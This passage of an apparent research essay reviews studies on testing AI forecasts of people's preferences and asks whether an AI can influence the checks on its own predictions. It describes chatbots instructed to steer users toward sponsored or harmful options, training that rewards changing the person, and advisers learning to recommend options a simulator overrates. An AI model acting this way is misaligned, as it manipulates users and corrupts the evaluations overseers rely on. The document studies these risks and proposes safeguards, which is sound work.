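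It isn't clear how much of people's behaviour this misunderstanding explains. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results, but found that it couldn't explain what people chose in closely related versions of the task. Cason and Plott had suggested that confusion about the procedure might also be responsible for the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports that the effect was still strong among participants who had valued a known sum of money correctly and could work out the payoffs of their choices.

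The precaution used in that last study would also suit checks on preference predictions. Before asking a customer to price a holiday, researchers could have her price a voucher for a known amount of cash. If she misprices the voucher, they have reason to distrust her price for the holiday. A customer who prices it correctly probably understands the procedure, though she may still know very little about the hotel.

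### Choices that people take back

When a person changes a choice after seeing what she did, that is sometimes the best evidence that the choice was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They began with six rules that economists commonly treat as requirements of rational choice. One is transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Another is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from three options should still pick A when one of the others is removed.

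For each rule, participants either endorsed it, letting it make a choice for them, or chose for themselves. This decision could affect their earnings, so they had a reason not to endorse a rule they didn't want to follow. They endorsed the rules about 85% of the time. They endorsed reversed versions, such as one that would choose C over A in the transitivity example, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with every rule they saw.

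Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to make violations likely. One example in the paper has three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | $10 |
| Gray | 40% | $6 |
| White | 20% | $7 |

Someone might choose black when offered black, gray and white, perhaps because black is plainly better than white, but choose gray when offered only black and gray. Removing white shouldn't change her choice, since she didn't want it. Participants who had endorsed a rule like this broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. The difference was not significant, so wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't help people follow it.

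Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The revised decisions could also count for payment.

| Response to a conflict | The six rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
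| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices. But people sometimes changed their choices to satisfy even the reversed rules, so some revisions may be deference to whatever rule is on the screen rather than corrections of mistakes. The conflicts that people left in place may reflect either firm preferences or fatigue. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to resolve, participants left 33% of their first conflicts in place but 65% of their last.

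Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People were reliably more likely to change their choices for a normal rule than for its reversed version in only two of the six cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers then tested the second rule in a new experiment with 451 people and confirmed the pattern, with smaller effects. For the other four rules, they think people may not have recognised the violation even when they were looking at it. People may instead have seen it and not minded, and some of the comparisons involved very few people.

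The independence axiom, one of the four, requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed in equal proportions with a third. The inconsistent choices between $30 and $40 lotteries described earlier violate it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reversed version equally often. So we can't assume that the people in Ellis and Huang's lottery study who chose inconsistently in this way would call it an error. An AI that corrected their choices might be overriding what they wanted.

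### Does revision bring introspection back?

A researcher who relies on revised choices asks people to judge which of two choices they stand by. That judgment is partly introspective, and observing behavior cannot replace it. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised decisions are closer to what people want because people have more information when they make them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, make a similar assumption when they have people reconsider inconsistent choices about hypothetical risks, and they call the original choices "untutored". But tutoring can also persuade people, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both of the main methods in this research as involving some "education" or "preaching".

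This kind of introspection is still easier than most of what researchers ask of people. Participants don't have to explain why they made their choices, and the evidence against introspection is strongest for such explanations. They also don't have to remember anything, because both choices are on the screen. And they can lose money if they revise a choice carelessly.

Suppose the owner picks Plan B over Plan A. The vendor then adds a third plan, which is the same as A but costs more, and she switches to A. Shown both decisions, she might say that the third plan made A look like a bargain and that she wants B after all. That is better evidence for B than either signature alone, but she may just be trying to look consistent. One good test would be to give her new choices with the same structure a month later, without mentioning the rule. If she no longer switches when a useless option appears,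 she has probably adopted the correction.

### Lives that nobody can hand out

Many of the preferences people care about most cannot be tested with real stakes. An experimenter cannot offer someone a real choice between a longer life, a different career and a happier marriage, and assigning such things by lottery would be wrong even if it were possible.

Economists have tried to infer these preferences from decisions people make anyway. For example, dangerous jobs often pay more, so the extra pay might show how much money people want to accept a higher risk of death. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* why this is difficult. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, the people who take them aren't typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Someone may also sincerely believe that life is priceless and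 still not wear a seatbelt. So even when people's lives are at stake, it is unclear what their decisions reveal about their preferences.

Abdel Haq and colleagues instead wrote 28 short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, friendships, income and death. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. They showed people pairs of stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public.

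| Compared with one person's choice | Correlation | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another participant's choice did. But the other participants weren't trying to predict anything, and their choices reflected their own tastes and lapses in attention. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understood individuals better than other people do.

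Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these influences with a simple model. They estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that in an average pair about 80% of people truly prefer the same story. The more popular story then gets

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

of the choices. A system that always forecast the popular story would match 71% of them. If every pair were like this one, two people would agree only 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of the time. So a system can beat another person's choice comfortably without knowing anything about the individual.

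GPT-5.4 seems to have done roughly that. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering at once and 92% when reasoning first, though both estimates are imprecise. On the same assumptions, a system that knew each person's true preference would match 85% of choices (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). A model could close most of the gap between 68% and 85% only by knowing about the person. But GPT-5.4's predictions didn't meaningfully improve when the researchers gave it a person's age, gender, marital status, number of children and answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and longevity. The researchers say their study can't establish whether a model can reveal a particular individual's preferences.

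The study also estimated how much income people would trade for other things. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its implied values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, it matched people's choices more often, but its implied values were less accurate, differing from people's by 50% to 150%. A higher match rate therefore didn't mean the model captured the trade-offs behind the choices more accurately.

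### What a hypothetical match leaves open

Nobody in the study had to live the life they picked. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair, and the typical participant took over two minutes per choice, so most were probably paying attention. But someone could choose a life of modest income and devoted volunteering because she admires it, without having to give up her salary. GPT-5.4 could predict that answer from books and obituaries that praise such lives, and both the answer and the prediction could be wrong about what she would choose if the offer were real.

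Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet be certain whether models recover people's preferences or reproduce their biases. The order of the stories, for instance, affected people's choices even though it had nothing to do with the lives described. It also affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers, about five times as strongly and in the opposite direction. Researchers could detect that bias because they randomised the order, but they can't randomise a culture's ideas about what makes a good life.

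The match does confirm part of the forecast. GPT-5.4 can predict fairly well what Americans say when they read about two lives and imagine having one of them, and their answers may be the best evidence available about how they value an extra ten years. To test the rest, researchers could follow participants for years and see whether those who favoured easier work over higher income turn down exhausting jobs. Even then, someone may accept such a job only to pay her rent, and would still prefer the easier life if she could afford it.

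## Can the AI influence the check on its own predictions?

All three checks compare a forecast with something the person later says, chooses or lives through. If the person has been using the AI system since the forecast, the system may have influenced what the check measures. Suppose the system forecasts that the owner of the publishing house will prefer Plan A, then advises her on the move for a month. She signs for A, she is glad of it a year later, and the firm pays its authors on time, so the forecast passes every check. The system may have understood her from the start, or its advice may have led her to prefer A, in which case a forecast of B could have come true just as easily.

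An AI can learn to influence the check without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system for matching what people later say or do, training will favour whatever produces matches, including changing the person. Better prediction also makes influence easier. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice, then used those models to shift people's decisions, generally without people noticing.

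### Forecasts that become accurate without improving

A forecast can even come true when the system knows nothing about the person. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. She didn't know the prediction and couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

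In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the extra dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger experiment, the figures were 42% to 45% with a supposed AI prediction and 15% without one. No AI had actually predicted anything, so people changed their choices only because they believed a prediction existed.

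Another 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The "AI" always predicted both boxes for some people and Box B alone for the others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because the people it predicted would take both boxes increasingly did so.

They had a good reason, because Box B was always empty and taking it alone paid nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people obey predictions. But many real forecasts also change the options people face. If a shop forecasts that a customer wants cheap shoes, it may show her mostly cheap shoes, and she will probably buy some. Anyone who looked only at the match rate would conclude that the shop was learning her preferences.

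### How influence reaches each check

A hindsight rating can reflect beliefs that the system gave the person earlier. If it told the owner that she would find a gradual move relaxing, she may remember an ordinary six months as relaxing. Research on recommender systems has found an effect of this kind. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes three laboratory experiments on whether a system's predictions affect people's own preferences, including their ratings of television programmes they had just watched. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues then tried different ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphical displays biased people's later ratings less than numbers did, but no display removed the bias. These people had tried the product themselves, so experience alone didn't correct the bias. The problem is worse when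 a person still believes something false after the outcome, as did the Claude users who still approved of conversations that had misled them.

An AI system can influence people's choices because it often decides which options they see and how to describe them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers pick a book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most of the readers. Readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher chose one 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Readers who used a chatbot told to promote those books chose one 61.2% of the time. When the researchers added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to the chatbot, the rate was 55.5%, which was not significantly lower.

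The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books can't have suited the readers better on average. Yet a system that always predicted "she will choose a sponsored book" would have been right three times as often as chance.

The readers then chose whether to keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it in each condition, and the differences were not significant, so this check didn't reveal the steering. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. That is roughly one in seven of the people who had kept theirs.

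Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. They may be right, since a catalogue contains many books that a reader would enjoy. But if so, keeping the book shows only that she finds it acceptable, and doesn't test a forecast of which book she would have picked on her own.

Long-run outcomes can change because the person's tastes or circumstances change. Suppose an assistant forecasts that the owner will be happier without her poetry list. If it schedules fewer readings and recommends smaller print runs, poetry sales will fall, and she may be relieved to close the list. Sales figures and staff records would be accurate, but they would describe a situation the assistant had helped create.

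Comparing the checks can expose some of the AI's influence, because persuasion can change what people say and what they do by different amounts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions, while a control group talked to an AI about something neutral. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised stated support for the petitions, but across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, the effect on support was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (0.05).

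An overseer's ratings and choices could therefore diverge when a system has influenced one more than the other. But both effects were positive on average, so a system could also push what people say and what they do in the same direction, and the checks would then agree because of its influence.

### Which version of the person should count?

If an AI can change what someone wants, it isn't obvious which of her preferences a forecast should match. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal statement. AI training usually assumes a single fixed reward function, which scores each step by how good it is for the person. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward as

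R_θ(s, a, s′),

where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and s′ is the state that follows. The new element is θ, which stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next state of the world and the next state of mind both depend on what the AI does:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The same step can now be good according to one θ and bad according to another. In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob rates this at −100. Once he has seen them he believes them, and from then on he rates being shown more at 100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0, and that the AI has three chances to show him the material:

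| Whose judgment counts | Value of showing it three times | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show it |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show it |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |

Bob gives a hindsight rating at the end. Carroll and colleagues say that optimising for this rating gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because Bob's earlier objections don't count towards the score.

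Judging by the original preferences seems safer, but it has problems too. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, under this rule the AI would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

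Using the preferences Bob would have had without the AI avoids some of this, but it ignores any improvement the AI makes to them, as a good tutor or therapist might. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as well off as with no AI. In Bob's case, the rule only allows the AI to leave him alone. They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

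The mathematics can't determine whether the AI should leave Bob alone, because the same numbers could apply to a change we would welcome. Suppose the AI gives Bob piano lessons instead. He dreads the first one, then comes to love playing. The table would be the same, but most people would no longer want the AI to leave him alone.

The fourth standard in the table seems the best one for testing whether a system understands someone, provided the person also has the relevant facts. If the owner would have chosen A after reading an accurate account of both plans, a forecast of A was right about her. But if she chose A only because the system had spent a month making her want it, her choice is poor evidence that the system understood her, even if she is now happy. Developers can use this standard to score forecasts, but not to decide which changes in a person a system should be allowed to cause.

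### Do real stakes protect the check?

Two experiments seem to disagree about how much AI advisers change what people want. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in someone else's situation, such as shopping for a fitness tracker on a budget. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o, and rated them again. One version served the user's interests. The other two had a hidden goal of steering people to a harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological strategies.

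In the financial scenarios, people shifted toward a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the first manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that had the strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral one. The figures in the paper's abstract are 62.3% for the first manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one, a smaller but still large gap. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful, so asking them whether the assistant had served them well would have revealed little.

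The products in these choices were imaginary, and participants' pay didn't depend on which they preferred. Someone might accept a chatbot's case for an imaginary fitness tracker without being willing to buy a real one.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did use real stakes. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice.

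People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The evidence that advice has no effect is weak to moderate. The results are compatible with AI advice changing the average donation by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1, compared with no advice.

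This experiment doesn't show that real stakes protect people from influence, because the AI had no instructions to persuade anyone. The amounts it did suggest averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to give different amounts. When asked directly how it would split the prize, the model gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation it accommodated the person it was advising.

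When researchers tell an AI to persuade people, it can do so even when real money is at stake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising money for Save the Children.

| Study | Was the AI told to persuade? | Were there real stakes? | Result |
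|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | No | About 60% shifted toward harm, against 28.3% with a neutral AI |
| Maier and colleagues | No | Yes, for the lottery winner | No detectable effect on donations |
| Salvi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, a book | 61.2% chose sponsored books, against 22.4% with search |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Yes | Yes, a signature | Signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 points |
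| Hackenburg and colleagues (donations) | Yes | Yes, money | Over three times as effective as canvassers |

The system's goal appears to matter more than whether the choice is real, although no single study varied both. The stakes were small in every study, and people may be harder to influence when the decision is as large as replacing a firm's accounting system. The subject also matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that explicitly steering a model to manipulate people affected their beliefs about finance much more than their beliefs about health.

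Maier and colleagues' results are still reassuring about ordinary use. They also show that high ratings for an adviser don't prove that it has changed anyone's behaviour.

### What simulated hindsight protects

Developers who use Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight can keep the adviser's conversation out of the world model's prompt. The simulation can then show authors going unpaid for two weeks under Plan B, even if the adviser told the owner that the plan is painless.

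The protection covers what the adviser says about an option but not which option it steers people to. Suppose the world model values Plan A correctly at 0.6 but overrates Plan B, giving it 0.8 when its true value is 0.3. The adviser can't raise either figure by what it says about the plans, but it can raise its score from 0.6 to 0.8 by persuading owners to switch from A to B, which lowers their real welfare from 0.6 to 0.3. With enough training, an adviser could learn to recommend options the world model overrates, without representing this as deception.

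A shared error is harder to spot. If the adviser and the simulator come from the same model, both may contain the same error, such as treating the new software as able to import old royalty records when it can't. The adviser recommends B because of this error, the simulated weekend goes smoothly, and the evaluator approves. The simulation seems to confirm the advice, but it relies on the same false assumption. When Liang and colleagues used the small adviser's own model as the simulator, utility was slightly lower than with the large model, but satisfaction was higher (0.49 against 0.41). The difference in utility is small and may be chance, but we would expect a gap between satisfaction and utility if the simulator misses some bad outcomes.

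The separation can also fail during training. If developers update the adviser and the simulator together and reward them for high ratings, the simulator can learn to produce pleasant futures. Using a frozen copy of the simulator would prevent that, but the copy would become outdated. The adviser's claims could also influence the simulator if it reads documents the adviser wrote, such as the adviser's summary of how the migration is going.

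Even with a perfect simulator, the AI could still influence the check in two ways. First, the evaluator in Liang and colleagues' method considers the earlier conversation as well as the outcome, so an adviser might be rated somewhat higher for being charming. Second, the AI could change what people want. Their theory covers an AI that makes people too optimistic about what they will get, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that preferences are fixed.

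### When two checks agree

A simple calculation shows how much the possibility of influence weakens the evidence. Suppose we think a forecast is equally likely to be right or wrong, where "right" means that it matches what the person would have wanted without the AI's influence. We run two checks. Each gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the forecast is right, both confirm it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is wrong, both confirm it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When both confirm, the probability that the forecast is right is

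0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI has moved the person so that both checks will confirm the forecast regardless. The probability that both confirm becomes

0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 = 0.748 if the forecast is right, and

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.328 if it is wrong.

The probability that the forecast is right is then 0.748 / (0.748 + 0.328), or about 70%. That is lower than the 80% from a single check that the AI couldn't influence. The two checks are better than that one only if the chance of influence is below about 14%.

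Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much:

| Checks that confirm the forecast | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| One, with no influence | 80% |
| Two, with no influence | 94% |
| Two, with a 30% chance of influence on both | 70% |
| Three, with a 30% chance of influence on all | 68% |
| Two with a 30% chance of influence, and one the AI can't affect | 90% |

The third influenced check slightly lowers the probability because uninfluenced checks that are right only 80% of the time often disagree, so agreement among all three makes it more likely that something has influenced them all. Even with two checks, agreement raises the chance that the AI has influenced the person from 30% to 56%.

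The 30% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for any deployed system. The calculation also assumes that the AI is equally likely to influence people whether its forecast would otherwise have been right or wrong. If it mostly influences them when the forecast would otherwise fail, agreement is even weaker evidence. In both cases, a single check that the AI can't influence is more useful than several checks open to its influence.

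### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers can record each forecast, with a date, before the system talks to the person. This stops anyone from revising a forecast to fit her answer or reporting only the successes. It takes little effort, but the system has to forecast without anything it would have learned from the conversation. It also doesn't prevent influence, since the system can still steer her toward the recorded forecast. Developers also need to record her initial view, as hindsight ratings require. Maier and colleagues recorded the initial choices of people who received advice, and those choices strongly predicted their final ones. But stating a view first may make people reluctant to change it, which would hide influence that they would otherwise have shown.

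Hiding the forecast from the owner keeps it from anchoring her later rating, but also prevents her from correcting it. If the system has wrongly concluded that she hates disruption, she could quickly tell it that it's wrong, but only if she knew what it had concluded. Hiding the content may not be enough to prevent influence, because participants in Naito and Shirado's experiments changed their choices without knowing what the AI had predicted. Hiding the forecast's existence as well would raise problems of consent. Secrecy also doesn't stop the system from acting on the forecast when it chooses which plans to show her and how to describe them.

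Another option is to limit the system's output. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, its effect on political attitudes fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Shorter answers also contain less of the information people wanted. The petition experiments found no sign that information was what changed behaviour, so this limit might protect ratings better than choices.

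The strongest safeguard is to compare the AI's users with a randomized group that never uses it. Suppose developers record the AI's forecasts of 1,000 owners' choices, then let a random half of the owners use the AI. If the forecasts match 80% of choices among the users and 65% among the others, using the AI accounts for 15 points of the accuracy among users. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because the AI may have told users facts that changed their minds. Giving both groups the same independent account of the plans would help separate the effect of such facts from the effect of steering.

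Sabour and colleagues had no such group. Their control group used a neutral assistant, so their experiment can't show how many of the 28.3% would have shifted toward a harmful option without any assistant. Having a group with no assistant means withholding help from people who might benefit, and such a group gets harder to find as more people use AI daily. Comparing against this group also measures only averages, as does the coin-flip trial of the two plans.

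In a variation, researchers assign some forecasts at random, much as Salvi and colleagues did with sponsored books. People should match a random forecast only by chance, so any matches beyond that rate directly measure steering. This requires letting a system push people toward arbitrary options, which may be acceptable for eBooks if researchers explain it afterwards, but not for medical treatment or a firm's accounts.

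Finally, developers can keep some checks out of training. Liang and colleagues measured utility without using it as a reward, which let them see that training on immediate ratings was harming customers. If they had rewarded both, they would have needed a third measure to find out whether either still tracked what it had before. The drawback is that the checks most worth protecting are often the ones that would make the best training data. Data on long-run outcomes is scarce, so developers need a good reason to withhold it from training.

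Keeping a check out of training removes the direct incentive to influence it, but a system that has learned to persuade people to rate it highly may also shift their choices as a side effect. The check also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to decide which models to release, because this selects for anything that helps a model pass, including influencing people's choices. Developers will eventually need a new check that they haven't used in those decisions.
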